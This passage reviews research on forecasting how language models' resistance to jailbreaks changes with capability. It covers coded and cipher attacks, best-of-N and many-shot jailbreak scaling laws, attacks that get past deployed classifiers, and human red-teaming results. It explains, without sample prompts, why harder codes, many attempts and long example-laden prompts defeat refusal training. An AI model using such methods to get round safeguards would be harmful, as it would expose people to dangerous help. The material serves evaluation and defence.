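The attacks differ in whether the target has trouble understanding them. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers adapt their wording to each target, but they write in ordinary language, which almost any chat model can understand. Since weaker targets already understand the requests, a more capable target doesn't help the attacker by understanding them better. It may, however, be better at recognizing what the requests are for. In the two-limit model, only the recognition limit matters here, so attack success falls as that limit rises.

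When an attack uses a code, its success also depends on how well the model comprehends the code. If the attacker can switch to a harder code that only the newer model can read, peak success depends on whether comprehension or recognition has improved more. A fixed code doesn't benefit from better comprehension, which would explain why the older codes became less effective across the Claude models while bijection learning did not.

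Wei and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and found both trends, one with role play and the other with a well-known encoding. The two trends can coexist even if Huang and colleagues' more ambitious prediction, that peak success will keep rising, turns out to be wrong.

The attacker's capability also matters less with codes. A simple program generates the random codes in bijection learning, which worked on most requests against the Claude models. Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, assume that a weak attacker, such as a random text generator, won't outperform a much stronger one. Capable people designed bijection learning, but the program running it needed no knowledge of psychology or any other subject on MMLU-Pro. It isn't clear what score to give such an attacker, so the capability gap has no obvious value.

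The results on reasoning are harder to reconcile. Longer reasoning protected the o1 models in most tests, but turning reasoning on made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more vulnerable to stacked codes. One reason may be that the o1 models usually only had to apply a clear rule in plain English, whereas Claude had to decode the request first. Zaremba and colleagues also found that attack success rose before it fell in some of their arithmetic tests. With very little reasoning, the model could not do the extra calculation the attacker wanted. With slightly more, it could, and with more again, it noticed that it should ignore the instruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been on the rising part of a similar curve. Testing it at several reasoning lengths with the same code would show whether attack success eventually falls.

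### Choosing between the methods

The capability gap is the better tool for a developer worried that a new open model will make attacks on an existing product easier. The product's difficulty curves would stay the same because the product hasn't changed, but its gap curve would show how much a stronger attacker gains. The evidence for using the gap also covers many more models, with 29 targets in Panfilov and colleagues' tests and five in Huang and colleagues' main comparison.

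The gap curve is much less informative about attacks that fail today because no model can follow them, since it counts an attack as failed whether the model was confused or refused. Difficulty curves can show that such an attack may work on a later model, and which settings to try first. Of the three, only the compute curves directly measure attacker effort, such as how much more effort an attack would take after another round of adversarial training.

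Suppose a gap curve predicts a 10% attack success rate against a new model for an attacker who tries to persuade it in plain language, and a difficulty curve predicts 50% for an attacker who can adjust the difficulty of a code. These figures shouldn't be averaged, because they describe different attacks. A developer who expects both should plan for a success rate of at least 50%, since an attacker can try one method and then the other.

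## Comparing with forecasts from the number of attempts

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. The number of attempts measures the attacker's effort, whereas the difficulty setting changes what the target model has to follow. Success rises with the number of attempts regularly enough that evaluators can test a model with a few hundred and estimate how it would fare against thousands. The estimate applies only to the model they tested because an attempts curve, unlike a capability-gap curve, has no term for the model's capability. Evaluators can't extend it to the next model without further assumptions.

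### Ten thousand attempts per request

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models up to 10,000 randomly varied copies of each of 159 HarmBench requests. They counted a request as broken if any copy got a harmful answer, and people checked every answer that the automated judge flagged. When asked once in plain English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests. With the varied copies, its ASR was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, compared with 89% for GPT-4o after 10,000.

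For most models, the results were close to a power law:

−ln(ASR) ≈ *aN*^(−*b*),

where *N* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −ln(ASR) by the same factor. When ASR is near 100%, −ln(ASR) is almost the same as the share of requests still unbroken. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply a *b* of about 0.28, which means that −ln(ASR) roughly halves with each tenfold increase. The same line would put its ASR at 88% after 100,000 attempts.

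To test the law, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final ASR, at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, although the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest ASRs. This is a fair held-out test of forecasts for more attempts on the same model, but it doesn't test forecasts for new models.

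The judge's false positives also distorted some of the curves. ASR seemed to level off for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, but the attack stopped trying a request as soon as the judge reported a success. If a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as unbroken even though it hadn't had its full number of attempts.

The exponent *b* was similar for many of the models, while *a* varied a lot. If the next model has a similar exponent, an evaluator could estimate its whole curve from a small number of attempts, but only once the model is available to test.

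The study allows a rough comparison between models. In all three model families, the more capable model had a lower ASR when the requests were in images. ASR fell from 88% on Claude 3 Opus to 33% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 67% on GPT-4o-mini to 56% on GPT-4o, and from 46% on Gemini 1.5 Flash to 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, the researchers did not retune the variations for each model, so these results are for a fixed attack.

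### More examples in one prompt

An attacker can also put more effort into a single attempt. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, another 2024 study, varied the number of example exchanges that came before a harmful request. On Claude 2.0, the attack did not work at all with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. They modelled its strength as

−E[log *P*] = *Cn*^(−*α*) + *K*,

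where *n* is the number of examples, *P* is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, and E means the average over requests. *C* sets the height of the curve, *α* sets how fast it falls, and *K* is a floor that may be zero.

Anil and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models tended to have a larger *α*, so the attack needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of success. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, suggests that this is because larger models are better at learning from examples in a prompt. In the pessimist's argument about codes, the attack also relies on an ability that grows with scale. But the published chart labels the models only from "tiny" to "huge", so an outsider can't use it to place a future model on the trend.

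Ordinary safety training raised the number of examples an attacker needed but did not reduce *α*. If *K* is zero, getting −log *P* down to a level *L* takes

*n* = (*C*/*L*)^(1/*α*)

examples. Suppose safety training doubles *C*. The attacker then needs four times as many examples if *α* is 0.5, but only twice as many if *α* is 1. The same improvement in training would therefore give less protection to a larger model, if its exponent is larger. A defence outside the model worked much better. In one case, classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, which nobody could have predicted from the model's own curve.

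### Why the average follows a power law

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, a request's chance of surviving *N* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how the average chance of survival over many requests can still follow a power law. This happens because requests differ enormously in *p*, and when *N* is large, nearly all the surviving requests have a tiny *p*.

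In a made-up test set of 160 requests, an attempt succeeds 10% of the time on 80 requests, 1% on 40, 0.1% on 20, 0.01% on 10, 0.001% on 5 and 0.0001% on the last 5. The table gives the expected number of unbroken requests for this set, and for one where every request has the average success rate of 5.3%.

| Attempts per request | Unbroken requests | Unbroken if all had the average chance |
|---|---|---|
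| 10 | 104 | 93 |
| 100 | 53 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 0 |

The number of unbroken requests halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, following a power law with an exponent of 0.30. The last column shows why the formula for independent attempts overestimated GPT-4o's ASR under bijection learning by so much.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* only if the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1). They also found that the failure rates on individual requests in the data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* fell exponentially. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the overall power law. Its ASR rose faster because the attack broke every request within the budget, leaving no very hard requests to slow the average down. Removing the hardest 20 requests from the example has the same effect.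 Only 7 requests then remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, and none after 10,000.

This suggests fitting the distribution of *p* across requests instead of drawing a line through the ASR curve. On synthetic data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues found that fitting the distribution cut the relative error by about a factor of ten.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested a similar method on real attacks. They assumed that *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimated its shape from *n* attempts per request. The forecast for a larger budget *N* is then

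ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − [1 − ASR(*n*)] × (*n*/*N*)^*α*,

where *α* now describes how rare the very hard requests are. If ASR is 60% after 100 attempts, the formula gives 80% after 1,000 when *α* is 0.3, but only 68% when *α* is 0.1.

Feng and colleagues tried three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, with two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true *p*, had an average error of 12.0 points. It counts a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, so its forecasts tend to be too low.

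They also found that ranking attacks by their ASR after only a few attempts can give the wrong order. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had the higher ASR with a single attempt, but a second had overtaken it by 15 attempts and led by 93% to 75% after 1,000.

### From a small test to a whole deployment

A developer also has to worry about large numbers of users who each ask something slightly different. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small sample of queries to forecast the worst query in a much larger one. They estimated the probability *p* that each query produces a harmful output, which can be above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time. They converted each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and kept the ten highest. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score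 at least as high, and extended the line to rarer queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has a *p* of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 0.1%. From the first threshold to the second, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a *p* of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%.

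The main tests covered requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using two Claude models and their base versions (the models before safety training). From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, Jones and colleagues forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so a minority of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to the whole sample.

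Most of these figures are for the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes little compute to calculate but differs from the chance of a useful answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

Even if no single query is very dangerous, the total risk can be high. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

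The method assumes that queries in the small sample and in deployment come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. Switching to a harder code violates the first assumption, and choosing the code in response to the model's failures violates the second. Replacing the model changes every *p*, so the evaluator has to start again with a new sample.

### Is there a single law?

Two papers from 2026 question whether a power law is the right curve even for one model. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the form of the curve. With no attack or a weak one, the share of unbroken requests falls as a power of the number of attempts. With a strong attack, it falls as

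1 − ASR ≈ *CN*^(−*ν*)*e*^(−*μN*),

where *ν* and *μ* are constants that depend on the attack and the model. The exponential term appears when even the safest requests have some minimum chance of success per attempt. If that minimum is 1%, *μ* is about 0.01. The extra term then cuts the number of unbroken requests to 37% of what the power law alone would give after 100 attempts, and to almost nothing after 1,000. A forecaster who fitted a power law to the first 50 attempts would badly underestimate the risk.

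The experiments used Llama and OLMo models, with another small model, Mistral-7B, as the judge. Under attack, Llama 3.2 3B clearly deviated from a power law, while a much stronger GPT model stayed close to one. Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. If they are right, a power law measured on a robust model may stop holding when somebody finds a better attack.

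*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) goes further and finds no fixed exponent. It covers five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For the main test, Biroli used two Qwen2.5 chat models and 400 AdvBench requests. He fitted a curve to 100 random variations of each request, then ran 10,000 variations. On the smaller model, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

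Biroli instead proposes that the logarithm of *p* is roughly normally distributed across requests, which implies fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution does. With this distribution, forecasts of the share of unbroken requests were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method on the same data. On the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so the choice of curve matters mainly for long extrapolations.

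Biroli also has a different explanation for exponential growth. Any finite test set has a hardest request, and once an attacker has broken nearly all the others, that request alone determines the rest of the curve. As this predicts, larger random subsets of the 400 requests followed the original curve for longer before turning exponential. But Biroli tested random variations, whereas Halder and colleagues saw the change to exponential growth with optimised attacks, so both explanations could be right. Adding more requests to the test set would help tell them apart. If the change then happens at a larger budget, the size of the test set probably caused it.

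The choice of judge greatly affected where the change occurred. On the smaller Qwen model, the hardest request took over at about 100 attempts with the main judge. With a stricter judge, this point was at about 20,000 attempts on the fitted curve. When people checked that model's answers, they found that 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the stricter judge. The forecasting method worked with either set of labels, but a developer who relied on the main judge would be forecasting how often it flags answers rather than how often they are harmful.

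Biroli adjusted the strength of the random variations for each model, aiming for a typical success rate of 1% to 5%. This makes each curve easier to measure, but it means the fitted values can't be used to compare how well models resist the same attack or to find a trend across models.

### Attempts do not all cost the same

Counting attempts can also mislead when one kind of attempt takes far more computation than another. *Risk Under Pressure* measures the total computation an attacker needs to reach an ASR of 50%, including what the target and the judge use. It tests ten small open models with at most ten attempts per request. On one 8-billion-parameter model, an attack that uses the model's weights to search for effective text needed almost 20 times as much computation as one that fills in ready-made templates.

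Increasing model size improved robustness much less than the rise in attack compute suggests. The weight-based attack needed 20 times as much compute on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 times as many parameters as the smallest one. Most of that increase came from running a larger model, because each step of the attack runs the target many times. After ten attempts, the attack's ASR was 99% on the small model and 73% on the large one. The template attack needed 2.8 times as much compute on the large model, and its ASR fell only from 99% to 94%.

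Safety training could also make a model more robust to one attack and less robust to another. After extra safety training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's ASR fell from 98% to 75% under an attack in which another model rewrites the request, but rose from 36% to 67% under the weight-based attack. A forecaster who assumes the next model will have better safety training therefore still needs a separate estimate for each attack.

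### Random attempts as draws from a range of difficulties

An attempts curve and a difficulty curve may describe the same process. Each random variation disguises a request to a different degree, so an attacker who makes many attempts is also trying many difficulties. *Babel* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a model on this idea. It measures how far each variation has moved from the original request, called the degree of obfuscation, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. Across 7,200 variations of a request, this degree was roughly normally distributed.

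They then assumed that the recognition and comprehension limits are sharp cut-offs, and that an attempt succeeds if its degree of obfuscation falls between them. The chance *p* that one attempt succeeds is the area under the normal curve between the limits. They used *p* to calculate each request's chance of at least one success in *n* attempts. Averaging these chances over 150 requests gave a curve that was almost exactly a power law between 10 and 1,000 attempts (R² = 0.998).

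That figure measures how straight the calculated curve is on a logarithmic chart, not how well it predicts a real attack on new data. Wang and colleagues report that its range was close to the real results. But the proof by Schaeffer and colleagues implies that many distributions of *p* would produce a similar line, including some that don't involve two limits. The match is therefore weak evidence for the model, though the model is still useful for thinking about what repeated attempts miss.

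Suppose random variations have an average difficulty of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Today's model has a recognition limit of 5 and a comprehension limit of 6. Its successor has limits of 6 and 8, so the range in which an attack can succeed is twice as wide.

| | Today's model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one random attempt succeeds | 2.1% | 0.13% |
| ASR after 100 random attempts | 89% | 13% |
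| Chance per attempt after retuning the average difficulty | 38% | 68% |

Few of the old attack's variations are now hard enough that the successor misses them, but an attacker who raised the average difficulty to the middle of the new range would find the successor easier to break. Repeated random attempts cover more difficulties than a fixed attack, but they still cluster around the same average.

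Evaluators can test the connection directly by recording the difficulty of every attempt. They would measure success at each difficulty, use the results to predict the ASR of a random mixture of difficulties, and then run that mixture with a larger budget. A correct prediction would be much better evidence for the two limits than a straight line would be.

For a forecast about a future model, it makes sense to extrapolate to the attacker's budget before looking for the peak. Suppose that at one difficulty setting, half of the requests succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. At a harder setting, every request succeeds 1% of the time. For a single attempt, the ASR is 10% at the first setting and 1% at the harder one. After 1,000 attempts, it is 50% at the first setting and almost 100% at the harder one. The evaluator can estimate the peak at the same large budget for each existing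 model, then use those peaks in the regression on capability.

With bijection learning, 100 attempts at each of 35 requests would take roughly 90 to 175 million tokens for one setting on one model. An approach that needs fewer tokens is to make a few attempts at every setting, then use most of the tokens on the settings where some requests have succeeded and on the next harder ones.

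## How earlier predictions turned out

Several researchers have published predictions about how robust later models would be, and some of those models now exist. Most predictions about jailbreaks covered only whether robustness would rise or fall, not by how much or when. The table also includes an older forecast about image classifiers because it gave both a figure and a date.

| Prediction | Made by | Figure | Date | Result by December 2026 |
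|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later models will learn codes that 2024 models could not | Huang and colleagues, 2024 | None | None | Right |
| Coded attacks may get stronger as models scale | Huang and colleagues, 2024 | None | None | Not known |
| Human attackers will become less effective once models pass them on an exam | Panfilov and colleagues, 2025 | 11% ASR against a model that scores 0.95 | None | Partly right, probably for a different reason |
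| The best image classifier will reach a certain accuracy under attack | Forecasters on Hypermind, 2021 | 70.4% | June 2022 | Too high by 3.8 points |

### Abler models do follow harder codes

Zhu and colleagues provided the largest check on the first prediction in May 2026, in a study of the jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it answers questions under a jailbreak. Most of their 28 jailbreaks used codes, and a model that cannot read a coded question will usually get it wrong, so this loss also roughly measures comprehension. The average loss fell from 33.1% of normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points) for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% (7.1 points) for Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking.

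Jailbreaks without codes, which relied on role play or injected instructions, greatly reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy, but the loss dropped sharply for the next model up, Claude Sonnet 4, and stayed below 10% after that. With complex codes, the loss shrank more gradually from one model to the next. We would expect this gradual change if the comprehension limit rises with capability, and it is much easier to extrapolate than a sudden jump.

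The weaker models' losses probably understate how often they failed to read a question, because a model can guess some answers correctly. Suppose a model normally gets 60% of four-option questions right, and a code cuts this to 40%, a relative loss of one third. If the code only affects reading, and the model guesses with 25% accuracy when it can't read a question, then it failed to read about 57% of the questions.

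Haiku 4.5 lost between 26% and 35% on every set of questions, however much reasoning they needed. The most capable models lost almost nothing on questions that mainly tested recall, and more on questions that took several steps to work out. Zhu and colleagues think that weaker models mostly fail at decoding, before they can start reasoning. If so, some of the loss that remains in the strongest models has little to do with comprehension, and an evaluator who used accuracy on hard questions to estimate the comprehension limit would underestimate it.

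Longer jailbreaks also reduced accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues counted the tokens that each jailbreak added to a question and found a rank correlation of 0.69 between this count and the average loss of accuracy (a correlation of 1 would mean that both put the jailbreaks in the same order). The correlation was 0.59 among the coded jailbreaks and 0.72 among the others, so the codes alone don't explain it. Prompt length could serve as a crude measure of difficulty for comparing very different attacks. It is less useful as a difficulty setting, because the longer jailbreaks also had more layers and more instructions, and nobody lengthened one jailbreak while keeping the rest of it the same.

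The fall from 33.1% to 7.7% is weak evidence about timing. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic released after Sonnet 4, so the researchers compared models of different ability rather than successive generations. Some of the improvement in the last step also comes from longer reasoning. Opus 4.6 scored unexpectedly low on ordinary questions in the standard set-up, so the researchers retested it with maximum thinking, and the 7.7% is from that retest.

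These results don't show that attack success is rising, because the questions were harmless and the models had no reason to refuse them. A separate test used 25 harmful biology prompts to check whether the jailbreaks could get past the classifier that Anthropic had deployed on three of the models. Most of the jailbreaks got almost nothing past it. Some complex codes got between 52% and 92% of the prompts through, but reduced the models' accuracy by roughly a third. These percentages are not attack success rates either, because they count every exchange that the classifier did not block, including any refusals or garbled replies.

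The study also covers only one family of models, and the models' developer ran it. Bias towards the company seems a minor worry, since the result is unwelcome to a developer. Covering only one family is a bigger problem. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other developers' models but have not tested any.

Huang and colleagues correctly predicted that more capable models would follow codes that weaker ones could not. They also made a more ambitious prediction, that the attacks might get stronger as models scale, but confirming it would require evidence from harmful requests.

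### A small test with harmful requests

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) used harmful requests. Three older or smaller models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1) tried to reply in code but produced gibberish or text too vague to be useful. Several newer or larger models refused when the code was easy but gave harmful answers once its difficulty passed a threshold, which varied by model. This pattern is expected when a model's comprehension limit is well above its recognition limit.

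The two Gemini models are the best comparison because they are successive generations of one product line. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no usable harmful answers in five attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash gave them in all five when the difficulty was high enough. If the attempts were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The size of the change is much less certain. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate from 48% to 100%, and no successes out of five with a rate from 0% to 52%. The attempts also seem to have been repeats of very few requests, so the results don't show what share of a varied test set the attack would break. Rivasseau used different versions of the attack on different models, which makes it risky to read a trend into the models' thresholds.

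Earlier results cast some doubt on whether the older models had reached their limit. In Huang and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4o learned random codes during a conversation and gave harmful answers on 9.7% of single attempts. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, could probably do the same. At a 9.7% success rate, all five attempts would fail 60% of the time. The gibberish may therefore be due as much to bad luck, or to the design of this particular attack, as to the model's limits.

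GPT-5.5 could communicate in code but mostly refused the harmful requests. The attack succeeded in one of five attempts when used alone. The refusals were longer than usual and offered related information, which Rivasseau took as a sign that the code had weakened the model's safety training without defeating it. Alternatively, GPT-5.5's recognition limit may have risen along with its comprehension limit. One success in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to 72%, so five attempts are too few to show how well the model resists the attack.

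In 2023, Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might follow a simple cipher that was too hard for GPT-4. Their guess about comprehension looks right, since GPT-5.5 follows codes of this general kind, and they were roughly right about the generation. But anyone who had also predicted that the attack would succeed most of the time once a model could follow the cipher would probably have been wrong about GPT-5.5, though they would have been right about Gemini 3 Flash.

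The prediction that coded attacks would get stronger with scale has not been settled. Testing it would require measuring peak success on several generations of models, with the same requests and attack budget. Zhu and colleagues measured comprehension on many attacks but did not measure harmful answers. Rivasseau did measure harmful answers, but with too few attempts to compare peaks.

### Would compulsory reasoning close the route?

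Rivasseau ran these tests with reasoning turned off, and expects that compulsory reasoning would stop the attack in its current form. A model that reasons before answering tends to restate the request in plain English, where its refusal training applies. Anthropic no longer lets developers turn reasoning off in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, so Rivasseau thinks that this model and its successors are mostly unlikely to be vulnerable. Compulsory reasoning would not, however, help a separate classifier that cannot read the code.

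This seems to conflict with the experiments on stacked codes, in which reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more vulnerable whenever a request had two or more layers. Both findings could be true if reasoning raises both limits in the two-limit model. For example, reasoning might raise a hypothetical model's comprehension limit from 4 to 7 and its recognition limit from 3 to 5.

| Difficulty | ASR with reasoning off | ASR with reasoning on |
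|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 39% | 18% |
| 6 | 11% | 53% |

At the lower difficulty, the model could already read most requests, so reasoning mainly helped it notice the harm, whereas at the higher difficulty it mainly helped the model understand what the attacker wanted. Rivasseau's codes had to be easy enough for a model to use without reasoning, so they would fall in the range where reasoning protects it. If the model always had to reason, an attacker could try something harder.

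Developers may also have improved how models reason about disguised requests since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make the older result outdated. The very low success rate of fixed disguises against Fable 5 fits Rivasseau's expectation, but it doesn't rule out a vulnerable range at higher difficulties. Rivasseau gives no success rates with reasoning on, and the prediction is still untested where it is most likely to fail.

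### Human attackers need longer, but they still get in

Panfilov and colleagues' forecast was about human attackers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) collected 537 successful conversations in which people spread an attack over several messages. The attackers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests against defences that automated, single-message attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. Frontier developers now use different defences, so the 70% figure is a rough starting point and can't be used as the first point of a trend line.

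The best later evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts measure how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the Institute's team, added two comparisons to the one in the Institute's trends report.

| What the experts compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, both on biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
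| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row supports the forecast's direction. The experts used an already public vulnerability on the earlier system but had to develop a new attack for the later one. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to do the same.

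Whether human attackers have become "less effective" depends on how much time they have. An expert with one hour would have broken only the first system, but one with a full working day would have broken both. The Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information that was almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. Anyone who took the forecast to mean that people would soon be unable to jailbreak the best models would have been wrong, at least up to the end of 2025.

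These times are also a rough measure, as Davies acknowledged. Each depends on which team did the testing and when, and teams improve with practice. The times may understate the increase in difficulty because more experienced attackers tested the later system. The time needed to develop an attack can also fall sharply once someone automates the work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When Zhu and colleagues ran it, between 92% and 100% of their 25 harmful prompts got past Anthropic's classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy.

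The attack barely reduced the model's accuracy, so difficulty following it does not explain why it succeeded. An evaluator who made forecasts by tracking harder and harder codes would therefore not have predicted the strongest attack of 2026 on deployed classifiers.

### What 54 models and 4,508 attackers add

More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that runs red-teaming contests. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and measure the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had rates of 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological misuse. Gemini 4 Neon, whose results came out a day later, had rates of 5.7% and 6.2%, so its chemical rate was about four times as high.

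Gray Swan also held a contest that month in which 4,508 people sent the models 5.7 million messages. About 2.8% of the messages broke a model, and roughly a quarter of the participants broke at least one. The break rate ranged from 0.3% for the most robust model to 11.4% for the least robust.

Panfilov and colleagues' forecast was for about 25 attempts per request, so success rates this low for single attempts do not by themselves confirm that human attackers are becoming less effective. If attempts were independent, 25 attempts at the contest's average rate would have a 51% chance of at least one success. The chance would be 7% for the most robust model and 95% for the least robust. Real attempts are not independent, so these numbers are probably too high for attempts at a single request. However, the contest counted every message as an attempt, including those that only prepared for a later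 one, which makes each attempt look less effective than it was.

The 11% forecast falls within the range of 7% to 95%, but so would almost any other forecast. To test the 11% figure fairly, people would have to attack models with known MMLU-Pro scores, using the same requests and number of attempts as the original study. The contest and the expert timings were designed for other purposes, so they can only be used to check whether the forecast got the direction right.

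### Capability or added safeguards?

Even if the forecast got the direction right, capability may not be the reason. Panfilov and colleagues predicted that people would struggle to jailbreak models that became more capable than the people attacking them. But in the last row of the table of expert times, experts took about thirty times as long to jailbreak the same model for biological requests as for other harmful requests. The model's capability cannot explain that difference. Davies attributes it to the developer's investment in protecting against a small set of dangerous requests, for example with classifiers that screen for them.

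Davies recalled that when he started in the field, people thought smarter models might understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful help. He has not seen evidence that this is the main source of improvement. When the Institute compared robustness with GPQA scores, more capable models tended to be a little more robust, but the link was too weak to account for anything like a fortyfold change.

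Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that scaling alone would not fix the causes of jailbreaks. They gave no figure, but their prediction has held up well.

A defender of the capability forecast could answer that the two causes are hard to separate. Developers spend more on protecting their most capable models, and they may use capable models to build better classifiers. Capability might then predict robustness quite well even if it doesn't directly cause it. But the prediction would fail for any developer who released a capable model without spending money to protect it.

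In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that attacks needing little skill succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every high-risk area tested. A public jailbreak made for the model's predecessor also worked without any changes, whereas fixed attacks had become less effective across the Claude 3 models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found a similar difference between models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

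Published comparisons don't always separate the model from the safeguards around it. For its safety index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models itself without safety classifiers (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). This is a sensible way to imitate what a motivated attacker would face. But a forecaster who plotted the scores against capability would be comparing some models alone with others that classifiers may have protected. If the closed models were also more capable, the classifiers' protection would look like an effect of capability.

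A model's safeguards can also change while its name stays the same. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its refusal test shift from day to day, which it takes as evidence that developers are modifying their safeguards. Rivasseau noticed a similar change in June 2026, when Gemini 3 Flash began to give shorter and less detailed harmful answers. A forecast about Gemini 3 Flash that was correct in May could therefore be wrong by June.

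### A robustness forecast with a figure and a date

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best results that AI systems would achieve on four benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the results for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, competing for a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark.

Three of the benchmarks measured capability: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU and Something Something v2 (recognising what happens in a video). The fourth, an adversarial version of the CIFAR-10 image collection, measured robustness. A classifier has to sort small images into ten categories after an attacker has slightly changed each one to cause a mistake, and the score is the share it still labels correctly.

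| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly.

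The CIFAR-10 forecast missed by a small margin, and by size of error it was one of the two better forecasts. The forecasters also gave probability distributions. The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside their 90% intervals, while the CIFAR-10 result was inside its interval but towards the edge of the distribution. The CIFAR-10 shortfall is weak evidence of a general pattern because it covers only one benchmark in one year.

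The second review, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), scored the forecasts for MATH and MMLU, where the best results had reached 69.6% and 86.4%, but left out the question about robustness on CIFAR-10. The two reviews therefore contain only one scored robustness forecast.

The second review is still useful for its method. By then Steinhardt had registered his own forecasts for the two capability benchmarks and his reasons for them, and he scored both forecasts. The results were at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither was a surprise. When he checked the sources of progress he had listed, he found that most had contributed, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. He also reminded himself that a new model could be better in one respect and worse in another, which applies well to jailbreaks.

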